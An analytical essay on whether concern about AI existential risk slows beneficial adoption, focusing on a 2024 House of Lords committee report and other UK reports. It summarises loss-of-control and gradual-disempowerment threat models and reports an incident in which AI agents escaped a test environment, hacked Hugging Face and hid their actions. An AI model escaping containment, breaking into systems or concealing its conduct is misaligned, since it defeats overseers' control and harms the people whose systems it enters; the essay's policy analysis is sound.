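# Does attention to existential risk slow the beneficial adoption of AI?

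## What does it mean to say that existential risk slows AI adoption?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's ability to shape its own future. The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who build, sell, study and regulate AI have since argued about the effects of this attention.

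One complaint about attention to existential risk is that it holds useful technology back. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that end-of-the-world messaging is "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful, as the technology site TechSpot reported. Another complaint is that it crowds out discussion of everything else. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) that if panic about AI centres on its killing us all, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. Huang is worried about how quickly society benefits from AI, while Mollick is worried about which of its harms get addressed. Public argument tends to combine these complaints and add a judgement that fear ought not to hold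 useful technology back, but they need to be separated before they can be tested.

### Extinction, catastrophe and present harms

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and wrongful automated decisions. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), gives the example of a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients but works less well for minority ethnic groups, which can happen when developers train a model on data that underrepresent them. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm short of extinction. In 2024, a House of Lords committee set the threshold at over 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage. One example is a virus that someone engineers with an AI system's help. The usual example of an existential risk is a system with greater intellectual capacity than humans (a superintelligence) that does not share human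 values and that nobody can control.

Some writers use these terms differently. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses "catastrophic" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for both large-scale terrorism and harm from autonomous AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual argument that loss of control could lead to extinction. As AI systems become more capable they also gain agency, roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. They get their goals from training, which can go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing or because a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the cases it met in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so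 systems with quite different goals would all tend to gather them, leaving less for people. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the danger as systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. If a resource-gathering system could do both, people might be unable to stop it before it took what they need to live. Computer Weekly's February 2026 summary of the same report said that AI systems were not yet capable of this and that there was too little evidence to tell when they might be. That summer, as Rough recounts, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The episode is a small-scale example of evading oversight, far short of the extinction the argument is about.

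*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an existential catastrophe could happen without a takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people in work, decisions and even companionship, that need goes away, and people could permanently lose their influence without any system having plotted against them. A hospital's scan-reading software has no bearing on a takeover, but widespread adoption is how the gradual catastrophe would happen, so someone who accepts the argument might want adoption to slow down.

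### Developing, releasing and adopting

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and adoption, and argues that each proceeds on its own timescale. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from legal practice: creating the next large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing law firms to use the tool is adoption.

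For disputes about existential risk, it is more useful to divide the process slightly differently, into development, release and adoption, because the proposed rules apply at different stages. A company develops a frontier model when it trains one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. It releases the model when it lets outsiders use it. Firms, public bodies and individuals adopt AI when they put existing systems to use.

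Hospitals can already buy software that reads chest scans, without anyone having to train a frontier model. In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to put such tools into 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its general hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed the rollout. The trusts bought in regional networks, which expected to agree contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three networks studied most closely agreed their contracts in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. By June 2025 the tools were in clinical use in 43 of the 66 trusts.

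The reasons were that clinical staff had little time to spare, some panel members doubted that they could tell one supplier's bid from another's, losing suppliers raised disputes and legal challenges, and IT systems and governance procedures varied from trust to trust. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a smaller case of the same kind, in which five NHS hospitals signed up for a tool to find spinal fractures on existing scans. The hospitals took 5 to 13 months to get from contract to approval of their data handling, and the four that did not withdraw took another 7 to 12 months to analyse the first patient's scan. Neither study lists fear of extinction as an obstacle.

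A rule can slow one of these stages without affecting the others. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government has not introduced such a law, which would probably not have affected a hospital choosing between two scan readers already on sale. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests new models before and after release. If a government delayed release until those tests were finished, the public would wait longer for a new model but could keep using older ones. By contrast, the data protection assessment that all five hospitals in the spinal-fracture project had to complete takes up a hospital's time but none of a frontier developer's.

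A delay in development can still delay adoption. If a hospital wants a product that needs next year's model, and that model comes a year late, the hospital will adopt the product late too. A long pause in development would therefore leave less to adopt, but only after a lag, and only among products that need the newer model.

### Three claims

The delay claim is that attention to existential risk makes beneficial AI adoption slower than it would otherwise be. This causal claim could be true or false regardless of how large the risk is.

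A second claim is the value judgement that concern about existential risk *should not* delay adoption. US Vice President JD Vance came close to this claim in a February 2025 speech in Paris, printed in full by The Spectator, when he said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Taken literally, that is a prediction, but its force comes from the judgement that winning matters more than worrying about safety, which adoption figures could not confirm or refute.

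The agenda claim concerns attention: that existential risk determines which harms policymakers consider and which they neglect.

None of these entails another. Suppose a hospital board reads about extinction and shelves its scan-reading software for a year, while ministers go on dealing with bias and fraud as before. Then the delay claim is true of that hospital, but the agenda claim is false. If the software was also missing tumours in some ethnic groups, and the delay gave its maker time to fix it, the value judgement looks wrong here too. If instead ministers spend every meeting on superintelligence and none on biased diagnosis, hospitals might buy as fast as ever, or faster, since nobody is writing rules about bias. In that case the agenda claim is true and the delay claim is false, but whether adoption should wait remains open; on the gradual story, perhaps it should. Finally, someone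 can hold that fear of extinction should never delay a hospital while believing that it never has, and that ministers attend well to present harms.

People in this debate combine the claims in different ways. Mollick complained about lost attention but also told Mills that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a harsher version of the agenda claim, that talk of existential risk is a convenient way for technology companies to avoid addressing known harms. But Lennard also cites classroom bans on AI as a sign of growing consensus against those harms, which suggests that Lennard does not want faster adoption.

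The delay claim and the agenda claim conflict in one respect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms, and the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases AI hype and investment. Huang holds that it frightens investment away. Both could be right about different investments, for example if the talk drew funds to frontier developers and deterred hospital boards, but they cannot both be right about the net effect on the same investment. The reconstruction also separates whether existential-risk talk causes a given effect, such as more hype, from whether that effect would distract anyone from present harms. Critics who show only that hype and existential-risk talk rose together have not established either claim.

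### Slower than what?

"Slows" is a comparative word, and the delay claim is empty until someone supplies the comparison. The right one is adoption in the same place and at the same time, with less attention to existential risk. In symbols, if *A* is the level of beneficial adoption in a given place on a given date, then

delay effect = *A*(less attention) − *A*(actual attention)

and the delay claim is that this number is greater than zero. Only *A*(actual attention) is open to observation.

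The delay claim is true of the NHS trusts only if more than 43 of them would have been using their tools by June 2025 had newspapers and ministers talked less about extinction. The trusts were behind their plan, but a programme can miss its plan for many reasons. The rate of growth in adoption doesn't settle the claim either, because rapid growth might have been faster with less talk of extinction, and slow growth might have been just as slow. Comparisons with another country or an earlier year help only to the extent that the two cases are alike in money, staff, software and law.

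The claim also depends on what "less attention" means. It could mean that nobody signed the 2023 statement, that newspapers gave it half the space, or that no scientist ever thought the danger was real. Someone who blames "messaging", as Huang does, presumably means something like less coverage. It matters too whether "slower" means that every hospital gets its software a few months later or that some hospitals never get it.

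### What could count as evidence

Much of the public argument offers no evidence. In September 2026 Huang called predictions of doom "hurtful" and said that they could scare young people away from college, because they fear that AI will eliminate their job prospects. This causal claim has the same form as the delay claim and may be correct, but *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports no data that Huang offered for it.

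Experiments come closest to the comparison that the delay claim requires, since the researcher creates both conditions. Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, without consistently lowering their concern about present harms. This counts against a simple version of the agenda claim, on which people can only worry so much and worrying about extinction leaves less concern for other problems. But the experiments measured only participants' views about risk, not decisions to adopt or regulate AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open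 what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Another approach is to ask adopters what held them up. Ramsay and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents, which can reveal much more than a questionnaire. But people can report only the causes they can see. If national nervousness about AI led to an extra form, the staff member filling it in might blame the delay on paperwork, which would be correct but incomplete. The sample would also miss any trust that alarm had put off AI altogether, because all 66 trusts had joined a programme to adopt it.

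It is hard to isolate the effect of a burst of warnings by comparing AI adoption before and after it, because other things change at the same time. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms were already in the news, as Lennard points out. Any of these might have affected that month's adoption figures.

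Budgets and laws are better evidence for the agenda claim than stated concern because they record what institutions did, but they are still hard to interpret. The British government set up AISI to test advanced models but has not legislated on frontier developers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, which is a present harm. According to Rough notes, it had not used those powers by October 2026. Concern about extinction may have pushed present harms aside, or the government may have done little about either. To tell which, we would need to know what the same government would have done had it heard less about extinction, and we don't have that comparison.

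### Why "beneficial" matters

The delay claim is about *beneficial* adoption, which adoption figures do not measure. User counts include fraudsters who clone voices and offices that pay for licences nobody uses. Total adoption can therefore fall while every useful application goes ahead, or rise while useful applications are missing.

The chest-scan tools that the NHS networks bought could flag urgent cases for staff to look at first. The LungIMPACT trial, which UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes as the largest randomised trial of its kind, tested this function in five NHS trusts and found no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. The trial left the rest of the patient's pathway unchanged, and the same software might do more good in a hospital that reorganised its clinics around it. But a hospital that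 switched on the tool and changed nothing else would still count as an adopter in any survey. If talk of extinction had deterred that hospital from buying the tool, adoption would have been lower, but as far as the trial could detect, its patients would not have been diagnosed any later.

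## Why did a House of Lords committee call existential risk a distraction?

*Large language models and generative AI*, published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 February 2024, is the fullest parliamentary statement of the delay claim. The committee had thirteen members and was chaired by the Conservative Baroness Stowell of Beeston. In the summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". But the committee also wanted the government to make safety tests mandatory for the most dangerous models and to take the power to stop their release.

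### Three years, 41 witnesses and a red flag

The committee examined how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were likely to develop over the next three years. It heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, held roundtables with small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google and UCL Business. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised the committee.

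The inquiry considered only language models over three years, so it was always likely to find the danger of extinction remote. People who fear extinction from AI mostly fear systems that do not exist yet and may not be language models, and nobody knows when such systems might arrive. The restriction was sensible for members who wanted to give ministers something to act on, but it makes their finding less informative about the 2030s than about 2026.

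The members described the government's task as a "Goldilocks" problem because it could regulate too much or too little. Their example of too much was the Red Flag Act of 1865, under which early motorcars could travel only behind a person on foot with a red flag. Their example of too little was the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but did not become compulsory for British drivers until 1983. Both examples concern badly timed rules about using a machine rather than fear itself. A government can talk about a danger for years without making any rule about it, and the Goldilocks framing doesn't explain how a minister's talk of extinction would affect a firm's decision about software.

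### The government's turn to safety in 2023

The committee set out a timeline to show that the government had changed course. In March 2023 ministers published a white paper with a "pro-innovation approach", which left oversight of AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and competition. They also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. In April it received £100 million and was named the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its job then included building British capabilities and encouraging the adoption of safe models.

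On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and eleven days later the government named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) disbanded the AI Council, an advisory body whose role since 2019 had included promoting the use of AI in business and society. In September the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. Two days later the government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose remit was to find ways to get the most benefit from data and AI. At the summit in early November ministers confirmed that the taskforce would become AISI. The work on public sector use and British capabilities stayed in DSIT.

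The body's tasks included adoption in April but no longer did in November. That was a real change of priorities, but the adoption work continued in another office, and the committee gave no figures showing that it shrank.

The government's budgets in 2023 do not suggest that safety had crowded out ambition, although its appointments and speeches might. AISI was to have about £400 million to the end of the decade, including £100 million in the first two financial years. Its allocation for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which 86.6 per cent was for capital spending. But the government also announced £900 million for a supercomputer and a national AI research facility in March 2023, and added £500 million in November. This brought the total for computing power to £1.4 billion, three and a half times AISI's budget to 2030. The committee thought even this modest beside private investment, since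 Microsoft alone was putting £2.5 billion into British data centres over three years.

The witnesses disagreed too. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought AI safety was important but said the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought earlier priorities, such as skills and industry adoption, were slipping. The Open Data Institute, a research body, thought the summit agenda reflected a narrow view of risk that large technology companies had done much to shape. But Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work was still balanced, whatever the public rhetoric. The committee found some support for her view, including a £400,000 competition for fairer AI and BridgeAI, a programme to support adoption.

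Hogarth defended the change, saying there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that the country should address it before "you can really start to think about the opportunities". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted that the government had veered in tone between innovation and risk, but said it had disbanded the advisory bodies to be more agile. The committee sided with Hall and concluded that attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

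Hogarth's remark is probably the best evidence for this conclusion, because Hogarth ran the taskforce and was describing a deliberate choice to address dangers before benefits. But the remark was about national security. High-stakes safety includes cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as extinction, and a government can focus on the first two without giving much thought to the third.

### From a remote risk to a distraction

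The committee's seven paragraphs on existential risk begin with a threat model in which people build highly intelligent AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage and then lose control, either gradually or to a system with conflicting goals. To indicate the scale, the committee cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological extinction event.

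The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Systems that could cause such an outcome do not exist yet.
2. Experts do not agree on how likely they are in the long run.
3. Existential risks will almost certainly not materialise within three years, and it is highly likely that they will not do so within ten.
4. Concern about existential risk distracts from more immediate risks and from opportunities.
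5. Therefore the government should keep watch, but must not let this concern distract it.

The main expert testimony for the first two premises came from Phil Blunsom and Stuart Russell, who appeared together on 19 September 2023. Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist at Cohere, a company that builds and sells language models, did not see a strong existential risk from them. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, partly agreed about the models of the day. He thought language models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". Among other things, they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need to overcome human resistance.

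Russell explained why this is hard in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, beats people by planning 60 to 80 moves ahead. But a robot has to send a command to its motors every millisecond, so 60 or 70 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People get round this by planning in layers. For example, a witness decides to attend a committee meeting long before deciding which foot to move first. Russell thought that layered planning was probably the biggest missing piece and that nobody really knew how to supply it.

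The committee left some of what Russell said out of its published argument. He told the members that many research groups were working on the missing abilities and making rapid progress, and that some of his distinguished colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years to figure out what to do". The committee quoted only his own more cautious estimate, that he could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years. Russell also said that because AI systems talk to hundreds of millions of people, they might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until the two sides fought a nuclear war without knowing why. If that could happen without long-term planning by the AI systems, their inability to plan is less reassuring than it looks.

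The third premise is a forecast without numbers, and the committee's conclusion depends heavily on what probability the members had in mind. The closest these paragraphs come to giving a number is citing surveys in which industry respondents put a 10 per cent chance on human-level intelligence by 2035. If "highly likely not" within a decade means 95 per cent, there is a one in twenty chance of an event that might kill everyone, and nobody would call it a distraction to worry about a bridge with a one in twenty chance of collapsing. If it means 99.99 per cent, the conclusion is easier to defend, although the expected loss would still be 700,000 lives if 7 billion people were at risk. The members also used the phrase "remote chance", which suggests something smaller than one in twenty.

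The word "exaggerated" is also a problem. It appears in the summary but not in these seven paragraphs, where the committee only hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew. To show that people exaggerate a risk, the committee would have to compare how worried they are with how worried they ought to be. It had some material on how worried people ought to be but offered none on how worried they are.

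Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth, because a risk can be remote without distracting anyone. For example, governments prepare for asteroid impacts, and people don't generally blame this for problems with public services.

### Who said that it was a distraction?

The fourth premise contains both the agenda claim (distraction from immediate risks) and something close to the delay claim (distraction from opportunities). The committee attributed it to "several stakeholders". The footnotes cite Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, and a written submission from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for the first claim, and one written submission, from Kairoi Ltd, for the second. This is very little support for a premise that the conclusion requires, given that the inquiry had 41 witnesses and 900 pages of written evidence.

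Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies, also had an interest in the answer. It warned the inquiry against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The committee itself observed at the start of its chapter on risk that some organisations may have interests in emphasising or downplaying it. The firm may be right about its competitors, but its opinion is not evidence that officials neglected biased software because they were thinking about extinction.

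The committee did have other critics to draw on. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, feared that dominant firms would distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks", and Hall's testimony about slipping priorities supports the same concern. But these are opinions about where attention was going, and neither source measured what that attention displaced.

Better evidence for the agenda claim appears in a different chapter. The March 2023 white paper had promised central teams to help regulators deal with AI in their own fields. In November 2023, witnesses from the regulators still did not seem to know what progress these teams had made. The department then told the committee that the teams had 23 staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination, had no AI governance specialists and no data scientists. The committee wrote that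 the slow progress "reflects prioritisation choices", and the delay did coincide with the government's work on organising its summit and setting up AISI. But the equality commission also reported that it had limited funding to hire data scientists, which would have been a problem with or without a summit. The committee did not try to show that the central teams would have arrived sooner if ministers had been less worried about extinction, as it would have needed to do to support the agenda claim.

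Copyright is a useful comparison because it was a present harm on which the committee thought the government had done too little. Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse* reported that members wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to complain of a "failed series of roundtables". Concern about extinction isn't needed to explain why the dispute dragged on, because the government told the committee it was waiting for the courts to interpret a complex area of law, and authors and AI developers disagreed about what the law already required.

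### What the inquiry found out about adoption

The committee warned that unless the government rebalances its strategy, Britain will fail to take advantage of language models, fall behind its competitors and come to depend on a few foreign companies. But it did not measure any effect of existential-risk talk on adoption. It did not survey firms that had put off buying AI or compare Britain with a country less worried about existential risk.

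These warnings are also more about the strength of Britain's AI industry than about adoption. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which develops open AI tools, said that the skills needed for AI safety often come from working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that if Britain did not become a centre for developing and using AI, it would probably lose influence over international standards. But a Leeds accountancy firm that runs everything on an American model has still adopted AI, and a country could adopt it faster than any other while depending entirely on foreign suppliers.

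One witness who did discuss what held adopters back, Zoë Webster, described a legal obstacle. Webster, who directed data and AI work at the telecoms company BT, feared that customers like BT would be held accountable for faults in a model without knowing how its developer had trained or tested it. She called such open questions "a limiting factor on adoption". The committee added that unclear rules damage business confidence, and that adoption in some industries was likely to follow public trust. It proposed accredited standards, auditing and a Law Commission review of liability, all of which involve more attention to risk.

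In its discussion of bias, the committee worried that adoption was too fast. Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the public use of evidence, told it that competition was pushing firms to adopt language models before there were adequate guardrails. The committee agreed and thought this could deepen inequality. It could consistently believe that careless uses of AI are spreading too fast and good ones too slowly. The problem would then be which uses are adopted, and the committee gave no evidence that fear of extinction holds back the good ones in particular.

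ITPro's headline, *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, turned a warning about what might happen into a claim that it was already happening.

Baroness Featherstone asked the expert witnesses whether the attention to risk and safety would affect innovation. Russell called the idea that regulation stifles innovation "a mantra of industry". He said phone service and flights were cheaper in Europe than in the United States because European regulators had enforced competition. Of AI, he said that "it is benefits only if safety". Blunsom thought regulation could help companies by settling ambiguities, for example in intellectual property law. The two professors assessed existential risk differently, but neither endorsed the assumption that safety rules must slow down useful products.

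### Tests, warning signs and captured regulators

The committee took catastrophic risk much more seriously than existential risk. It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule one out, and it described three ways one might happen: the release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools, and a sudden failure in infrastructure such as water or electricity. McLean confirmed that such events, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to publish warning indicators as an immediate priority.

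The committee also thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from developers. OpenAI's recent leadership upheaval had shown that the people a government makes a deal with can change suddenly, and Britain had no safety-testing agreements with Chinese firms. The committee therefore recommended mandatory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results going to the government. If a model credibly threatened public safety, ministers would be able to require changes, suspend its release, or order a recall. The committee said the tests should not create undue barriers for smaller or more open developers.

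The members asked AISI to address present harms by developing ways to find and reduce bias and other social risks. They wanted its advisers to include ethicists and social scientists as well as security experts. They asked officials to guard against regulatory capture by measuring how new policies affect competition and bringing in outside critics. They also wanted more openness about the interests of senior appointees. Hogarth had invested extensively in AI businesses before his appointment, although the committee said that nothing suggested a link between those investments and the change in policy.

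Such tests could delay the release of a new model and the products that need it. The committee was therefore willing to accept some delay to useful AI if the reason was the risk of a catastrophe rather than of extinction.

That distinction is hard to maintain when testing models. Russell had proposed "red lines" that would disqualify a model, including copying itself, breaking into another computer system and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Self-copying matters mainly to people who worry about loss of control, and weapons advice to people who worry about mass casualties, but one institute would test for both. If the government had taken the committee's advice to worry less about existential risk and test more for catastrophe, ministers' speeches would have changed more than AISI's work.

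### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The government sent a formal response, which UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023) lists among the inquiry's publications. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in office by the time the House debated the committee's findings on 21 November 2024. In her opening speech, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell said that the government had taken forward some of the committee's suggestions about a register of AI risks and that DSIT had published conflicts of interest for key senior figures. Neither the old government nor the new one had impressed her on copyright.

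Stowell restated the delay claim more strongly than the committee had. She told the House that "We cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation", and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. She pointed out that France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain, and that the new government had cancelled investment in a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Both examples concern public spending, and she did not attribute either to fear of extinction. She still asked for better early warning of catastrophes and for safety tests, as long as they applied only to the largest and riskiest models.

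Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the inquiry, agreed that the government needed a more positive vision. He also said that AI could pose an extinction risk, as world leaders, scientists and the heads of AI companies had recognised, and asked for guardrails like those in medicine and defence. One can therefore accept the committee's advice about opportunities without accepting that existential risk is a distraction.

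Lord Strasburger dissented more sharply in the same House of Lords debate. He praised the inquiry and had no doubt that the technology's effects would be comparable to those of the internet, but he asked what harms would come with the benefits. He was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development, which he thought was happening without any meaningful attempt at regulation, except possibly in the EU. Unlike Stowell, who worried that the country would be too frightened to act, he thought it had hardly begun to protect itself, and he could cite the committee's own list of dangers in support.

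The mandatory tests did not follow. When peers debated superintelligence in January 2026, the government's spokesperson said that ministers were ready to take further action but declined to speculate about legislation, according to the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* (2026). This weakens one version of the delay claim. A British law on frontier models might have delayed some products, but Parliament has not passed one, so the prospect of a law could have delayed them only by making firms nervous.

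### The forecast in late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast ends in February 2027, about two months from now. No existential catastrophe has happened, so the forecast will almost certainly prove correct. This is weak evidence that the committee judged the risk well, because someone who had put the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty would also have expected none by then. The ten-year forecast, which runs to 2034, is a harder test.

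The premise about planning has held up less well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, a year and a half after Russell gave evidence, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year if it continued.

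To finish a job that takes a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, a model has to break a goal into parts and keep them in order. That is at least a limited form of the layered planning that Russell said was missing, so it is no longer accurate to say without qualification that these models cannot plan. However, the tasks are largely software tasks, and the model fails half the time at that length. Nobody tries to stop the model during these tasks, so METR's figures do not show that any system could overcome determined human resistance. Russell had told the committee that solving the planning problem would make AI systems "far more useful to us" and also far more dangerous. Progress on planning makes adoption more attractive, but it has also weakened one of the committee's reasons for calling the risk remote.

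In early 2024 the committee described a catastrophic scenario in which AI agents could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated hacks. It cited research suggesting that such capabilities did not yet exist. The agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face came close to that description, although the damage was far below the committee's threshold for a catastrophe. Warning indicators like those the committee had asked AISI to publish would help ministers decide how much to worry about such an incident.

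## How have other British reports framed AI risk?

Parliamentary committees and government departments wrote about the dangers of AI before the Lords committee called existential risk a distraction, and have written much more since. They disagree about which harms matter most and whether Britain needs a new law. But since 2018 several of them have argued that people will not use AI widely unless they trust it, and will not trust it unless somebody manages its risks. If they are right, some attention to danger speeds up adoption, contrary to the delay claim.

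### The reports of 2018 to 2024

A different Lords committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. Its main concerns were a few large companies' control of data and the risk of building past prejudices into automated decisions. Some researchers feared that outlandish stories about AI would turn the public against their work, an early form of the argument that attention to AI risk slows adoption. The committee accepted that press coverage was sometimes sensational, but thought the government should build trust by explaining the risks rather than promoting an entirely positive view. It proposed five ethical principles, including one that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It considered a general AI law inappropriate at that stage.

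In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges of governing AI. Bias came first, privacy second and the existential challenge last. The committee did not endorse the view that AI threatens human life, but reasoned that governments had to protect national security if such a threat was possible. It wanted an AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass.

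By May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had become less insistent. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it endorsed the existing approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own field, but said the next government should be ready to legislate. It believed AI could deliver on its promise if the government secured public trust. It also found gaps in voluntary testing. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although such testing was meant to be a focus of its work.

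The government published *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, in October 2023. It covered first harms to society such as false information, lost jobs and bias, then misuse by criminals and terrorists, and only then loss of control. In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but added that many experts considered such a threat very unlikely.

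Three months later, the Lords committee reached much the same view of how likely extinction was. The government had responded to this remote and uncertain danger by holding a summit, while the committee warned against distraction. They disagreed about how much attention a small chance of extinction deserves, and estimating that chance cannot settle the question by itself.

### Growth and security in 2025

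Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the prime minister, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for the new Labour government. Ministers published it in January 2025 and agreed to take forward all fifty recommendations. Most of them concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, and Clifford mainly warned that Britain would fall behind the United States and China. On safety, he argued that well-designed regulation could speed up adoption, while ineffective regulation could hold it back in fields such as medicine. He also recommended continued support for AISI.

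Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, described the plan in a letter to the Commons science committee later that month (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that ministers were building on steps to ensure AI safety and boost public trust, and were therefore "now in a position to harness AI's incredible potential". He enclosed the final International AI Safety Report with the letter. Kyle treated safety as a condition of adoption that the government had done enough to meet.

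In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Lords committee had asked it to work on bias a year earlier, so the change did remove one present harm from its focus. But fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too, and the government's stated reasons for the change were crime and national security rather than extinction.

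Given these decisions, the Lords committee's fear that the government was preoccupied with high-stakes safety seems out of date. Little more than a year after the committee's report, ministers were promising growth and had removed "safety" from the institute's name.

### The human rights committee

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, is about harms that AI already causes. The committee, whose members come from both Houses, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It concentrated on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and an effective remedy for people who suffer harm. The report's examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, software that flags workers for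 discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public without consent.

The committee thought such harms could happen quickly and at a huge scale, partly because it is often unclear why a system produced a given result, and partly because people may not know when AI is being used on them. If software flags a worker without her knowledge, she can't challenge the flag, and the manager who bought the software may be unable to explain why it flagged her. If a thousand employers use the same product, they may all repeat its mistakes.

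British law mostly applies when somebody puts an AI system to use, which leaves the responsibility with users rather than designers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) instead proposes a dedicated AI bill that would sort systems by risk and place few requirements on those that pose little danger. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and some uses would be illegal. Every company in the supply chain would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks, in proportion to its role. A single regulator, independent of government, could punish companies that did not. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

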